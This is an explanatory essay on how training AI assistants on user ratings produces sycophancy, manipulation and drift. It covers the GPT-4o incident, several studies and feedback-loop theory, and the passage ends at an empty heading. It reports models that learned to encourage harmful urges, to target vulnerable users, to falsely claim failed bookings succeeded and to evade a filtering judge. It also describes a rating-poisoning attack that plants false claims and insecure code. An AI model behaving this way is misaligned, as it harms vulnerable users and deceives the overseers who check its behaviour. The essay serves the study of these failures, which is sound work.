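OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o over 24 and 25 April 2025, when about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The new version flattered users. More seriously, it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged them to act on impulse and reinforced negative emotions, according to OpenAI.

The update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data, including an additional reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, but it doesn't explain what that signal measured. OpenAI also saw cases in which a user's saved memory made the flattery worse, but had no evidence that memory did this broadly. Memory may have this effect because an assistant with notes about someone's hopes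 and beliefs has more to agree with.

Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI assessed it separately, but small effects can add up. If a candid answer leads a flattering one by 0.10 and each of three changes cuts that lead by 0.04, the candid answer stays ahead after any one change, but all three together put the flattering answer ahead by 0.02.

OpenAI tested the combined model before releasing it. The offline evaluations generally looked good, but none of those it used to approve launches tracked sycophancy. In the A/B test, the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. That result was weaker evidence than it appeared. OpenAI's A/B tests measured ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, and the company had trained the model partly on ratings, so a model that had learned to win approval by flattery would also do well on them.

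Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its changed tone and style. Nobody explicitly reported sycophancy in this round of testing, although the company had discussed the risk for some time. OpenAI gave more weight to the good numbers from everything else than to a vague objection from a few experts, and later called this the wrong decision.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded from the public's reaction and its own data that the model was misbehaving. It changed the system prompt late that night to reduce the damage and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

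OpenAI describes this episode more cautiously than the many people who retell it as proof that training on thumbs-up ratings makes a chatbot flatter its users. It calls its findings an early assessment, writes that each change "may have played a part", and describes user feedback as *likely* to have amplified the shift. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company had blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. It also mentioned there that it already used ratings to teach its models, so the April update gave ratings a new role in training but didn't introduce them. To find out how much the new signal mattered, OpenAI would have to train the same model with and without it and compare the results, but it reports no such comparison in either account.

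### What OpenAI has changed since

OpenAI promised to block a launch over problems with a model's behaviour, including its personality, even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to give hands-on testing more influence, add sycophancy tests to its launch process, and sometimes let volunteers try a new model in an "alpha" phase before release. It said it would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations. In its first statement, it had promised to weigh users' long-term satisfaction heavily.

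OpenAI has kept its promise to test for sycophancy. In the system card for GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, it reported that the sycophancy score on a fixed set of prompts fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main model. It also reported that in early A/B tests, sycophantic responses became 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying ones. These live figures are preliminary and the company's own, but they measure sycophancy, which the April A/B test had left out.

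That October, OpenAI expanded the standard set of tests it publishes for its models to cover emotional reliance and responses to delusions, psychosis and mania. Emotional over-reliance and harm to mental health were among the dangers OpenAI had linked to the April update.

The other promises are harder to check from outside. OpenAI said it would use an alpha phase "in some cases", so a launch without one doesn't break the promise. We could judge whether testers have more influence only if OpenAI reported which launches the testers had stopped and which of their objections it had overruled. The promise about long-term satisfaction concerns the weights on OpenAI's reward signals, and neither account of the incident gives those weights.

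Critics dispute that the new testing is adequate. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit of chatbots, cites legal filings which claim that GPT-5's system card revealed woefully inadequate testing for behaviour that could lead to tragedies. The filings argue one side of a lawsuit, so they aren't independent confirmation. It is harder to dismiss the audit's broader complaint that, apart from a few reports by OpenAI and Anthropic, the public knows little about how chatbots behave across hundreds of millions of users.

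Some users also objected when GPT-5 replaced the older models. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* describes the powerful bonds that people, including those with no delusions, had formed with those models. Nobody knows how many of the users who objected missed the flattery rather than a familiar tone or a feature they relied on. Still, a company that judged the change only by immediate approval would have had a reason to reverse it.

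### Learning to manipulate simulated users

OpenAI withdrew its update within days, so the incident doesn't show where further training on approval would have led. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, continued such training until the ratings stopped improving, using simulated users. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training and behaved well in nearly all of the test situations. Training repeated four steps:

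1. The current model talks to users in situations that another language model has written, such as someone struggling to stop gambling.
2. A language model playing the user rates each response from 1 to 10.
3. The best-rated sixteenth of conversations count as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down.
4. Training makes the first group of responses more likely and the second less likely, and the new model goes back to step 1.

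The training method, Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), needs only single responses marked good or bad. This suits live ratings, since users rarely rate two answers to the same message. The table shows the four kinds of situation and what the model learned in each.

| Situation | What earned good ratings | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| A user confides a harmful urge, such as drinking or theft | Support for the urge | To encourage it, sometimes with practical advice |
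| A user wants to book a flight, hotel or event, but the booking tool fails | Not hearing about the failure | To claim the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of it |
| A user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | A pleasant experience after trying it | To leave out the risks and nudge the user towards it |
| A user asks about a political subject | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

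Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme. In one example, a pharmacist with a gambling addiction was thinking of taking medicine from work to sell. The trained model called the plan clever and offered advice on avoiding detection. Training Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters also made harmful behaviour much more common.

The researchers designed the feedback to be exploitable, and parts of the set-up are artificial. The booking tool always failed, and users who gave in to a harmful temptation reliably enjoyed it for the rest of the conversation. The experiment therefore shows what a common kind of training does when users reward harmful answers, but not how often real users reward them.

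#### Finding the vulnerable 2%

Most people wouldn't reward a chatbot for encouraging their addiction. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the first situation with a mixed population in which as few as 2% of users would reward harmful support, while the rest preferred honest advice. The model learned to give harmful support to the 2% and to behave properly with almost everyone else.

Some arithmetic explains why such a small minority is enough. Let $v$ be the share of vulnerable users, $g$ the rating gained by giving them a harmful response, and $l$ the rating lost by giving one to anybody else. A model that treats everyone alike changes its average rating by

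$$vg-(1-v)l$$

if it becomes harmful. With $v=0.02$ and $g=l=1$, this is $0.02-0.98=-0.96$, so the harmless model wins easily. But a model that can recognise vulnerable users collects the gain $vg=0.02$ and avoids the loss. However small the minority is, targeting it still raises the average.

In the main experiment, the model could read a short description of each user, like the notes in a saved memory, which described vulnerable users as gullible or heavily reliant on the chatbot. In further tests, where half of the users were vulnerable, the researchers replaced these descriptions with an arbitrary clue: vulnerable users liked red and the others liked blue. The model learned to target the users who liked red, and did so faster than before. It made more mistakes when the opening messages were identical and it had to work out from the conversation which users were vulnerable. In that case,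 it behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and 20% of conversations with the others.

This kind of harm is easy to miss in testing. If a model gives harmful responses to only 2% of users, an average over all users changes very little, and a test prompt without the clue that triggers those responses produces a normal answer. The trained models often did no worse than the original on public tests for sycophancy and toxicity, and in the version with 2% vulnerable users there was no difference.

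#### Why the safeguards only partly worked

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing standard safety examples into the training data. Even when these made up as much as 75% of the data, the model still learned to encourage harmful urges. But it scored better on public safety tests, so a developer relying on them would have thought the problem was shrinking. The added examples presumably taught the model to answer requests like those in the tests, but didn't remove the reward for pleasing vulnerable users.

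They then had GPT-4o-mini judge each conversation and remove harmful ones before training. This often reduced the harm, but none of the four versions they tried worked best in every case. In the conversations about harmful urges and politics, the judge removed the worst examples, but the model could still learn to behave harmfully from the borderline ones that remained. In the booking task, the judge could see that the booking tool had failed, and its instructions gave hiding such errors as an example of deception. It caught the lies but missed gentler tactics. The model stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded and began to question whether the user really wanted to travel, for instance by mentioning the weather in New York.

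Having a trained model write out its reasoning before answering didn't help much either. The model almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user, so a developer who searched the reasoning for bad intentions could easily find none.

### What real users reward

Studies of real people have since provided part of the missing evidence. In a 2024 experiment by Wen, Zhong and colleagues, paid judges accepted more wrong answers from a model after it was trained to win approval, and users gave Meta's chatbot more hearts when it said goodbye needlessly. Neither result involved serious harm. The closest evidence on harm comes from Anthropic's study of disempowerment, by which Sharma and colleagues mean the distortion of a user's beliefs, moral judgements or actions.

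According to Anthropic's summary, about 1 in 1,300 conversations with Claude had severe potential to distort the user's beliefs, about 1 in 2,100 their moral judgements and about 1 in 6,000 their actions. Around 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential to disempower the user, compared with under 1% of those about software. Claude most often distorted beliefs by agreeing with something the user already suspected, and rarely by inventing something outright. It answered claims about stalkers or secret missions with words like "CONFIRMED", and users built further theories on each reply.

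Users also mostly asked for what they got, such as a verdict on a partner or a message they could send word for word, and they seldom pushed back. Anthropic concludes that reducing sycophancy is necessary but not sufficient, since a model can take over someone's decisions without flattering them.

#### Ratings before and after acting

Sharma and colleagues found that users rated such conversations well, except when the users seemed to have acted against their own values or adopted a moral judgement that wasn't theirs. The finding is based on a sample of more than 500,000 rated conversations. Some of the dissatisfied users had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude wrote, and came back to say "it wasn't me".

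The study didn't follow anyone over time, and the high and low ratings came from different conversations, so the results don't show that people liked the advice at first and changed their minds later. Because the researchers identified the second group partly by expressions of regret, low ratings in that group are also expected almost by definition. People who sent such a message and were happy with the result, or who never returned, would often be missing from it.

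The high ratings from people who had adopted false beliefs are more informative. Some of these users had acted on those beliefs by ending relationships, cancelling subscriptions or preparing public announcements, and most of those who acted still held the beliefs. Asking for their ratings later wouldn't have corrected the feedback.

This fits the central assumption in Williams and colleagues' experiment, that some users reward responses that harm them. Disempowerment was also more common among vulnerable users, but this doesn't show that Claude had learned to target them. People in a crisis ask for different things, and being equally obliging could do more harm when the request is "tell me what to do". Each person rated only the conversation they had, so the study also can't show that users would have rated a better answer lower.

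The measurements have other weaknesses. Claude Opus 4.5 assigned each conversation to one of four levels, from none to severe, and more than 95% of its labels were within one level of a human's. This standard is lenient because a mild case labelled moderate counts as a match. In the rated conversations, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, rising sharply around June. This roughly coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but Sharma and colleagues don't attribute the rise to any model. It was gradual, and the people who gave ratings may also have changed.

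Anthropic studied its own product here, just as OpenAI investigated its own failure. Anthropic has since run a pilot in which three outside institutions designed and carried out studies of Claude's usage data with the tool formerly called Clio. This lets outsiders choose the question, but they still use Anthropic's data and tool.

### Planting false claims through ratings

The users discussed so far have been sincere, but someone could also give dishonest ratings to change what the assistant tells everyone else. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) showed that this may not require writing the model's responses or touching its training data, neither of which an ordinary user can do. It can be enough to ask questions that sometimes lead the model to produce a false claim, and then reward it when it does.

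They tested this mainly on Zephyr-7B, a small open model, and checked it on another of about the same size. In the standard set-up, 200 of the 2,000 training examples were malicious and the rest were ordinary feedback. They tried to plant facts about an imaginary animal, false financial news and a tendency to write code that skips a security check.

On multiple-choice questions, the method raised the rate at which the model chose the false statement about the animal from 5% to 65%, and the false news from 34% to 80.7%. Scores on a general knowledge test hardly changed, so a developer who looked only at overall ability would have missed the change.

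On open-ended questions, the model went back to its original answers about the animal and the news even when 2,000 of 5,000 examples were malicious. In a preliminary run with 5,000 malicious examples out of 10,000, it repeated the planted claim 16% of the time. Most people ask chatbots open questions, so the effect is much weaker than the 65% suggests. The insecure code is more worrying, because it appeared in 60% of the model's open-ended solutions with only the standard 200 malicious examples. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it's easier to make a model prefer something it already does sometimes than to make it assert a new fact.

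They also found that the number of malicious examples mattered more than their share. With a hundred of them among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still gave the false news in 73% of multiple-choice answers. Their explanation is that malicious ratings all shift the model in the same direction, while ordinary ratings concern other subjects and don't counteract that shift. If this held at any scale, collecting more feedback wouldn't protect a company. But Meta's heart predictor learned from a million examples, which would dilute a hundred malicious ones about a hundred times more than in this test.

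The choice of training method may matter too. With DPO instead of KTO, the paper reports an effect of 11% on multiple-choice questions and 5% on open ones. It describes these results as comparable, but 11% is far below the 65% reported with KTO. Both methods also trained the model directly on the rated responses. A company might instead use ratings to train a reward model and combine it with other signals, which would put several steps between a vote and the model. It is unknown whether those steps weaken the attack. Hillel and colleagues couldn't examine commercial safeguards, though they contacted the major providers.

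The paper calls for companies to audit and clean their feedback but doesn't test a defence. Several ordinary precautions should help:

- limit how much any one account can contribute to training
- remove groups of near-identical conversations
- ignore praise for a claim that the user supplied in the first place
- check factual claims against reliable documents before rewarding them
- scan code for known security faults, whatever its rating.

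An attacker could get around the first of these by using many accounts, and the second by varying the wording. The last two are sturdier because they don't depend on working out who is honest. They also catch cases where sincere users reward a mistake.

### Using approval more safely

Ignoring user approval altogether would be a mistake. OpenAI finds that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, and users know better than anyone what they meant and whether an answer helped them. Expert judges have blind spots too, and Williams and colleagues expect models to learn to exploit paid annotators and AI judges as well. Users' ratings in a small test had supported releasing the flattering GPT-4o, but their feedback after the release was among the signals that led OpenAI to withdraw the model within days.

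Giving ratings a small weight is the simplest remedy. In the café example, a weight of 0.1 makes the candid answer win comfortably. In general, the flattering answer wins when its lead on ratings, $\Delta u$, is large enough compared with the candid answer's lead on everything else, $\Delta m$:

$$\Delta m<\frac{w}{1-w}\,\Delta u.$$

With $w=0.1$ and $\Delta u=0.2$, the flattering answer still scores higher if the other signals favour the candid one by less than about 0.02. A small weight on approval therefore works only where the other signals clearly favour candour. On Sharma and colleagues' artificial prompts, Anthropic's standard reward model neither strongly encouraged nor strongly discouraged disempowering answers, so even a small weight on approval could decide the result in such cases. Meta's chatbot also broke safety rules slightly more often with a weight of 0.1 on hearts.

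A company could ask people a month later whether the advice had been useful, which should catch many messages that users wish they hadn't sent, but not false beliefs that they still hold. Counting how often users return is a worse measure, because a dependent user returns every day. Better training on long-term outcomes could also make a model better at raising someone's satisfaction next month by changing what they want. Williams and colleagues tried conversations of up to ten turns and saw no significant increase in harm compared with conversations of one or two turns, but they attribute this to unstable training and expect manipulation to become more effective as the methods improve.

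A separate safety reward, or a judge that can cancel a thumbs-up, is a sensible addition. It works best against harm that an outsider can recognise from the conversation, such as support for drug use, and badly against harm that looks like ordinary caution, as with the assistant that talked people out of booking. Developers should therefore test a judge on subtle cases from the training conversations, especially conversations with vulnerable users, because an average score will hide failures on these cases.

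A company could also make targeting harder by leaving saved memories out of the rated conversations it uses for training. Paid annotators are harder to target because the model usually has no information about them. Leaving out memories would give only limited protection, since the model in Williams and colleagues' experiment could often identify vulnerable users from the conversation alone.

Ratings are probably safest when used to choose which conversations to review. If many people dislike an answer, reviewers can find out why and write a better one. They should also review a sample of popular answers, particularly on subjects such as health, money and relationships. In the café example, a reviewer who has the budget can see that the rent is too high without waiting a year to learn whether the owner regrets the positive rating.

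## How errors accumulate over repeated updates

Each time a company retrains its assistant, it changes the training data it will collect next, because users react to what the latest version writes. Over time, users also learn which requests work, pick up the assistant's phrases and sometimes its opinions, and judge new answers by what they are used to. A mistake in one update can therefore distort the evidence the company would need to correct it.

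### How failures become lessons

Suppose an assistant succeeds at 30% of its tasks and learns from the attempts users accept. Users accept 90% of its successes but also 30% of its failures, out of politeness or because they can't tell. Of 100 attempts, they accept 27 successes and 21 failures, so 44% of the attempts it learns from are failures. If a bad update lowers the success rate to 20% and users accept successes and failures at the same rates as before, they accept 18 successes and 24 failures, and the share of failures rises to 57%.

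This doesn't mean that every such loop gets worse. In the first case 56% of the accepted lessons are successes, nearly double the assistant's own rate, so an assistant that learned to reproduce that mixture would improve. Let $s$ be the current success rate, $s'$ the rate after such an update, $a$ the share of successes that users accept and $b$ the share of failures. Then

$$\frac{s'}{1-s'}=\frac{a}{b}\cdot\frac{s}{1-s}.$$

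With $a=0.9$ and $b=0.3$, the odds of success triple in each round, so the assistant's success rate rises from 30% to 56% and then 79%. The rate falls only if something else goes wrong. Users might approve of failures more often than successes, the assistant might get so few lessons that one or two bad ones dominate, or failure might be easier to learn than success, as giving up is easier than finishing a task. All three seem to have played a part in Kongsilp's experiments.

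### A simulated year of nightly training

Kongsilp ran 127 simulations, some a simulated year long, in which a small model (Qwen3 with 0.6 or 1.7 billion parameters) learned from its own work. Each day the model attempted 30 tasks, a simulated user reacted, and a judge chose which attempts to learn from. Each night the model trained on the chosen attempts, along with other recent lessons. Kongsilp mainly wanted to find out who should be the judge.

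Most of the runs took place in WebShop, a simulated online shop where the model had to find and buy what a user asked for. A test on 50 other shopping tasks gave it a score from 0 to 100. Before training, the smaller model scored about 13. The table shows average scores with three of the judges, in up to five runs each.

| Who chose the lessons | Day 7 | Day 14 |
|---|---|---|
| The true outcome of each purchase | 62 | 63 |
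| The model itself | 55 | 27 |
| The model itself, after hearing the user's reaction | 45 | 23 |

A model that judged its own work improved quickly and then lost most of what it had gained. In five year-long runs where the model judged itself after hearing the user, the average score peaked at 52 around day 6, was back to 15 by day 14, and ended the year at 5. A run that learned from true outcomes stayed between 55 and 64 after its first two weeks. Kongsilp also tried four ways of storing the lessons in the model's added weights, including two that froze older weights to protect them, but the score fell by day 14 with all four.

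In the shop, the model learned little besides how to complete a purchase. Before training, it bought something in only 19% of the test tasks and usually ran out of steps. After two weeks of learning from true outcomes, it bought something in 99% of them, though its purchases matched the requests no better than before. In the runs that collapsed, it ended up buying something in only 4% of tasks. The simplicity of this skill makes the results less surprising, because a single example of giving up can teach a model to give up, but it also means the results may not carry over to subtler skills.

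#### Thanks for trying

Kongsilp then had a separate model, which stayed fixed during each run, score the user's reactions. In one set of runs, the simulated users behaved more like people and were often polite about failures. One asked for a pair of men's loafers, and the assistant bought nothing. The user said that was fine, thanked it for trying and left. The judge gave this reaction its top score, so the assistant learned from the failed attempt as if it had succeeded.

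In three of the five runs in this set, the model learned from between one and three such reactions on the first night. Scores in those runs fell to between 0 and 3 the next day and never recovered. The model mostly failed from then on, so it had little but failures to learn from, and they made up at least 96% of all the lessons in those runs. The other two runs reached scores of 55 and 57.

Kongsilp rebuilt the judge to check first whether the user had given a clear verdict on the result. On the same recorded reactions, the new judge mistook 1.0% of polite complaints and give-ups for success, compared with 15.8% for the old one, but it also missed more real approval. Four of five runs with the new judge scored between 53 and 60 on day 14, while the fifth learned from one give-up on the first night and fell to 0.

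Even the four good runs declined to between 9 and 22 by day 60, although at most 10% of their lessons were failures. They got about two lessons a day, compared with at least 20 for runs that used the true outcome. The shortage of lessons is an obvious possible explanation, but Kongsilp didn't test it by limiting the true-outcome judge to two lessons a day, and some earlier runs had kept their gains for two weeks with even fewer lessons.

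#### Customers who couldn't see the result

The simulated shopper always knew whether the purchase was right, unlike the customers in Kongsilp's customer-service test, $\tau^2$-bench. There, 80% of the conversations the judge accepted were failures. In one, a customer asked the agent to cancel all their flights and thanked it even though it hadn't done so. The customers' gratitude was sincere and the judge had interpreted it correctly, so interpreting their reactions more accurately wouldn't have helped. Over 30 days, the larger model's success rate across all the test tasks fell from 23% to 4%.

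The formula above partly explains this. Before any training, the judge found approval after 6% of completed airline tasks and 30% of failed ones. With $a=0.06$ and $b=0.30$, one round should lower a 25% success rate to about 6%, and in the experiment it fell to 2% over the month. In retail, the judge found approval after 50% of completed tasks and 6% of failed ones, which should have led to rapid improvement, but success fell from 11% to 3%. These rates are rough because the judge had found only 34 approvals in the early conversations, and lessons from one kind of task can also damage performance on another.

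When the larger model was trained on examples selected by their true outcomes, about three quarters of them came from airline tasks, which were easier for it. Its success rate on airline tasks rose from 28% to 35%, but its success rate on telephone-service tasks, which it wasn't trained on, fell from 32% to 10%. So even with failures kept out of the training data, a model can get worse at other tasks if most of the successes are of one kind.

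#### How strong is this evidence?

Across 97 two-week runs in the shop, runs with a larger share of failures among their lessons tended to end with lower scores (a correlation of −0.81). This is partly circular, because a collapsed model produces only failures to learn from. The correlation also weakens to −0.61 without the runs that learned from true outcomes, which had no failed lessons and the highest final scores.

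The first night is a better test because every run starts at about the same level. Of 20 runs with a separate judge, seven learned from a failure on the first night, and six of those ended with scores of 3 or less. None of the other 13 collapsed, though one learned nothing and stayed at 6.

This single-author preprint used tiny models and simulated users, and Kongsilp designed the shoppers. Most conditions had only three to five runs. The comparison between judges also isn't quite fair. In the shop, the model could retry failed tasks under every judge except the true outcome. The retries added a different kind of training, which may account for some of the decline. One bad example also wouldn't ruin an assistant trained on millions of conversations, but a larger sample only averages out random errors. If most users thank the assistant for a particular kind of failure, more conversations will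 add more of the same misleading feedback.

### The goblins

A small bias in a reward can also grow from one version of a commercial model to the next. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains that ChatGPT began to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in its metaphors because of a reward used in personality training. The reward did not come from users' ratings.

OpenAI first noticed ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins in November 2025, after it launched GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and a safety researcher who had seen "goblin" in a few responses asked colleagues to include the word in their investigation. They found that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch and its use of "gremlin" by 52%. The increase didn't seem alarming at the time, but it was bigger with GPT-5.4 a few months later.

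ChatGPT mentioned the creatures most often to users who had chosen its "Nerdy" personality, whose instructions called for playful language. That personality produced 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

The instructions could explain some playfulness but not why the habit kept growing, so OpenAI compared responses the model had written to the same tasks during reinforcement learning, some with creature words and some without. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to score the responses with creature words higher, and did so in 76.2% of the datasets it checked.

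OpenAI applied this reward only when the model had the Nerdy instructions, but as creature words became more common with those instructions, they rose by nearly the same proportion without them. Behavior trained in one setting can spread to others because the model uses the same weights in all of them.

The words could then re-enter the model through its training data. The model wrote more responses that mentioned goblins, OpenAI used some model-written responses for supervised fine-tuning, and the fine-tuned model became even more likely to mention goblins. A search of the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 found many examples with "goblin" or "gremlin", along with raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons and frogs, though most of the mentions of frogs were legitimate.

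OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward, and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause. GPT-5.5 mentioned creatures more often than GPT-5.4 had without the Nerdy instructions, even though OpenAI never offered the personality with GPT-5.5. In Codex, its coding product, the company resorted to instructing the model to avoid the subject.

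The comparison of responses is good evidence that the reward favoured the words. It's less clear how much of the later growth came from the recycled responses, since OpenAI doesn't report training a model with the reward but without those responses. GPT-5.5 may have been exposed to both.

The case is a clear example of drift, a gradual change that nobody chose. No test score collapsed, and one "little goblin" in an answer could even be charming. The word "goblin" is easy to search for once somebody suspects a problem. A slight increase in how often a model agrees with people would be harder to spot, and it might be less obvious than the flattery that led OpenAI to withdraw a GPT-4o update within days.

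### When does retraining settle down?

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives a mathematical account of models that change the data they learn from. In its example, a bank predicts that a loan applicant may default and so charges a higher interest rate. The higher rate makes the loan harder to repay, which makes default more likely. When the bank retrains its model on the resulting defaults, the model learns partly from the effects of the bank's own decisions.

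Let $\theta$ stand for the model's parameters, and let $D(\theta)$ be the distribution of data that people produce when the bank uses that model. The loss $\ell(Z;\theta)$ measures how badly the model does on an example $Z$. Retraining finds the parameters that would have done best on the data produced under the current model:

$$\theta_{t+1}=\arg\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{Z\sim D(\theta_t)}\,\ell(Z;\theta).$$

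A model is performatively stable if this step returns the same model:

$$\theta_{PS}=\arg\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{Z\sim D(\theta_{PS})}\,\ell(Z;\theta).$$

In words, a stable model is the best one for the data that it brings about itself, so there is no reason to retrain it. Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining reaches a single stable model, wherever it starts, if

$$\varepsilon<\frac{\gamma}{\beta}.$$

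Here $\varepsilon$ is how sensitive people are to the model, and it limits how far the data can shift when the parameters change by a given amount. The other two numbers describe the loss. If we picture the loss as a bowl with the best model at the bottom, $\gamma$ is the least that the bowl curves in any direction, and a larger $\gamma$ means the best model moves less when the data shifts. $\beta$ limits how much the slope can change for a given change in the model or the data.

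Each round of retraining multiplies the distance between two models by at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$. If that factor is 0.6, at most about 0.6% of the original distance is left after ten rounds, because $0.6^{10}\approx0.006$. If the factor is 1 or more, the proof does not guarantee that the distance shrinks.

Without enough stability, retraining can swing back and forth forever. Suppose users complain about clarifying questions when an assistant asks them often, and about wrong guesses when it rarely asks. If the company gives each round of complaints its full weight, it will train the assistant to stop asking, then to start again, and so on. Perdomo and colleagues give a similar example in which the model alternates between 0 and 1, although the best value is one half.

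A stable model can still perform badly. If people react only weakly to the model, every stable model is close to the best one. But *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs cases in which retraining reliably converges on the worst possible model. In these cases, the stable model is the best fit for the data it produces, but a different model would fit its own data far better.

#### Why the guarantee doesn't cover assistants

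Language models don't meet these conditions. A neural network's loss isn't shaped like a single bowl, because many different settings of the weights produce the same text. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) avoids part of this problem by letting the data depend on the network's predictions instead of its weights. A company would still need to know how sensitive its users are to changes in the model, and $\varepsilon$ has no established value for chatbot users.

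The theory also assumes that $D$ is fixed, so that releasing the same model twice would produce the same data. But people behave differently after a year of using an assistant than they did on the first day, and the world changes too. *Partially Performative Prediction* (Lee and Zrnic, 2026) extends the framework to data that changes both because of the model and for outside reasons. Retraining may then have no fixed target to settle on, and can at best follow a moving one.

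Finally, the theorem assumes that the developer sees all of $D(\theta)$. In practice, a bank never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid, and a company gets no rating from most users. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) shows that retraining only on cases with known outcomes can skew the model and undermine the guarantee. Kongsilp's models had the same problem because they learned only from attempts that a judge had accepted.

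*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, points out that retraining is not guaranteed to converge when the conditions fail. This doesn't necessarily mean that an assistant will get worse.

#### A more hopeful result

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, argues that retraining can work even when the model has a strong influence on the data. He assumes that what people do depends partly on something the model can't change, such as the real quality of a video, and partly on the model's own prediction. If $f^*$ is the quality and $f_t$ is the current prediction, the average response is $\alpha f^*+\beta f_t$, where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the strengths of the two influences. ($\beta$ has a different meaning here than in the condition above.) Retraining then gives

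$$f_{t+1}=\frac{\alpha f^*+\beta f_t}{1+\delta}.$$

The developer can add a penalty, $\delta$, to keep predictions small. If there is no penalty, and 10% of people's response comes from quality and 90% from the model, each round removes a tenth of the remaining error. About 35% is left after ten rounds and 12% after twenty. If the model's influence is strong enough to make $\beta$ 1 or more, a large enough penalty still makes the process converge. The predictions will be too small or too large overall, but will rank the videos correctly.

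This suggests that feedback loops need not spiral out of control. For assistants, though, the outcome depends heavily on what the stable part of the feedback is. If people reliably enjoy agreement, whatever the current model does, then that enjoyment is part of $f^*$, and retraining will converge on flattery. Repeated retraining would not have fixed the customer-service agent in Kongsilp's experiment either, because its customers' gratitude consistently tracked something other than success.

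### When users and models shape each other's beliefs

In the cases described so far, users' reactions change, but their underlying beliefs and tastes could stay the same. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) consider what happens if people also adopt views from an assistant that learned those views from people. They suggest that this loop will reduce the variety of opinion and may leave a whole population confident in something false.

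In their mathematical model, each of $N-1$ users repeatedly gets a small amount of noisy evidence about some quantity. Users tell the assistant what they believe, and it combines their beliefs and reports the result to everyone. The users treat the report as independent evidence, although it already includes their own earlier opinions, so they count the same evidence twice. They then tell the assistant their new, overconfident beliefs, and it counts the evidence again.

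Let $\lambda_1$ be the weight that the assistant gives to each user's belief and $\lambda_2$ the weight that each user gives to the assistant's report, where 1 means trusting it as much as one's own belief. The group fails to reach the truth if

$$(N-1)\lambda_1\lambda_2>1.$$

Above this threshold, confidence in the recycled beliefs grows exponentially, while new evidence arrives at a steady rate and soon makes no difference. With 100 users, having both weights above 0.1 is enough to cross the threshold.

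An assistant with millions of users wouldn't necessarily cross the threshold, because the weights would change as the number of users grew. If the assistant simply averages its users' beliefs, then $\lambda_1=1/(N-1)$ and the condition becomes $\lambda_2>1$, which means users would have to trust the assistant more than themselves. That is believable for tax law or an unfamiliar illness, but less so for things people see every day. The model also leaves out fact-checking and any knowledge the assistant has from other sources, and Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that both work against lock-in.

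They also simulated the process with 100 copies of a small language model, each with an opinion on a controversial question, such as whether a falling population is good for future generations. An "authority", played by the same model, read and summarised all the opinions, and the copies then updated their views. On all four questions, initially varied opinions ended up bunched near one extreme. But the instructions specified how much the copies should trust the authority, and none of them received new evidence, so some convergence was almost certain.

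The evidence from real users is less clear. Qiu and colleagues studied about 838,000 WildChat conversations from a one-year period and measured the variety of moral, political and religious ideas in users' messages. If a new model version has learned from people influenced by the old one, variety might start to fall faster when the new version arrives. By their main measure, the trend turned downwards at all three version changes they could test. Over the whole year, however, variety fell in conversations with GPT-4 and rose in those with GPT-3.5.

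A new version might also attract different people or suit different tasks, so Qiu and colleagues followed the most active 1% of users and controlled for who they were. All six measures of variety fell after version changes, but only two of the drops were statistically significant. The researchers call the evidence early-stage and aren't certain why the drops occurred. A narrower range of subjects also doesn't show that anyone came to believe something false.

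#### When tastes drift too

In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) study a similar loop with tastes instead of beliefs. In each round, a model generates examples, users pick the ones they like, and the developer trains the next model on those picks. Users' tastes then shift slightly towards what the new model produces.

If the developer trains only on the picks, small differences grow. An item that users slightly prefer becomes more common, which makes them like it more. Wei and colleagues prove that any item can take over completely if it starts with a large enough advantage. They tested this with a model that generates pictures of ten kinds of things, such as aeroplanes and cats. When the simulated users initially preferred aeroplanes, the share of aeroplanes rose from about 10% to over 95% in 20 rounds. Cats took over instead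 when the users initially preferred them.

When 90% of the training data in each round came from the original collection of photographs, all ten kinds stayed close to their original shares, whatever users had liked at first. Wei and colleagues present this as consistent with their theorem that enough original data leads to a single outcome. But the theorem can't explain the result, because with their settings it guarantees a single outcome only if generated pictures make up less than about one ten-billionth of the training data, and in the experiment they made up 10%. The evidence for this protection therefore comes from an experiment with simulated users, and a company can't use the theorem to work out how much original data it needs.

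### Model collapse

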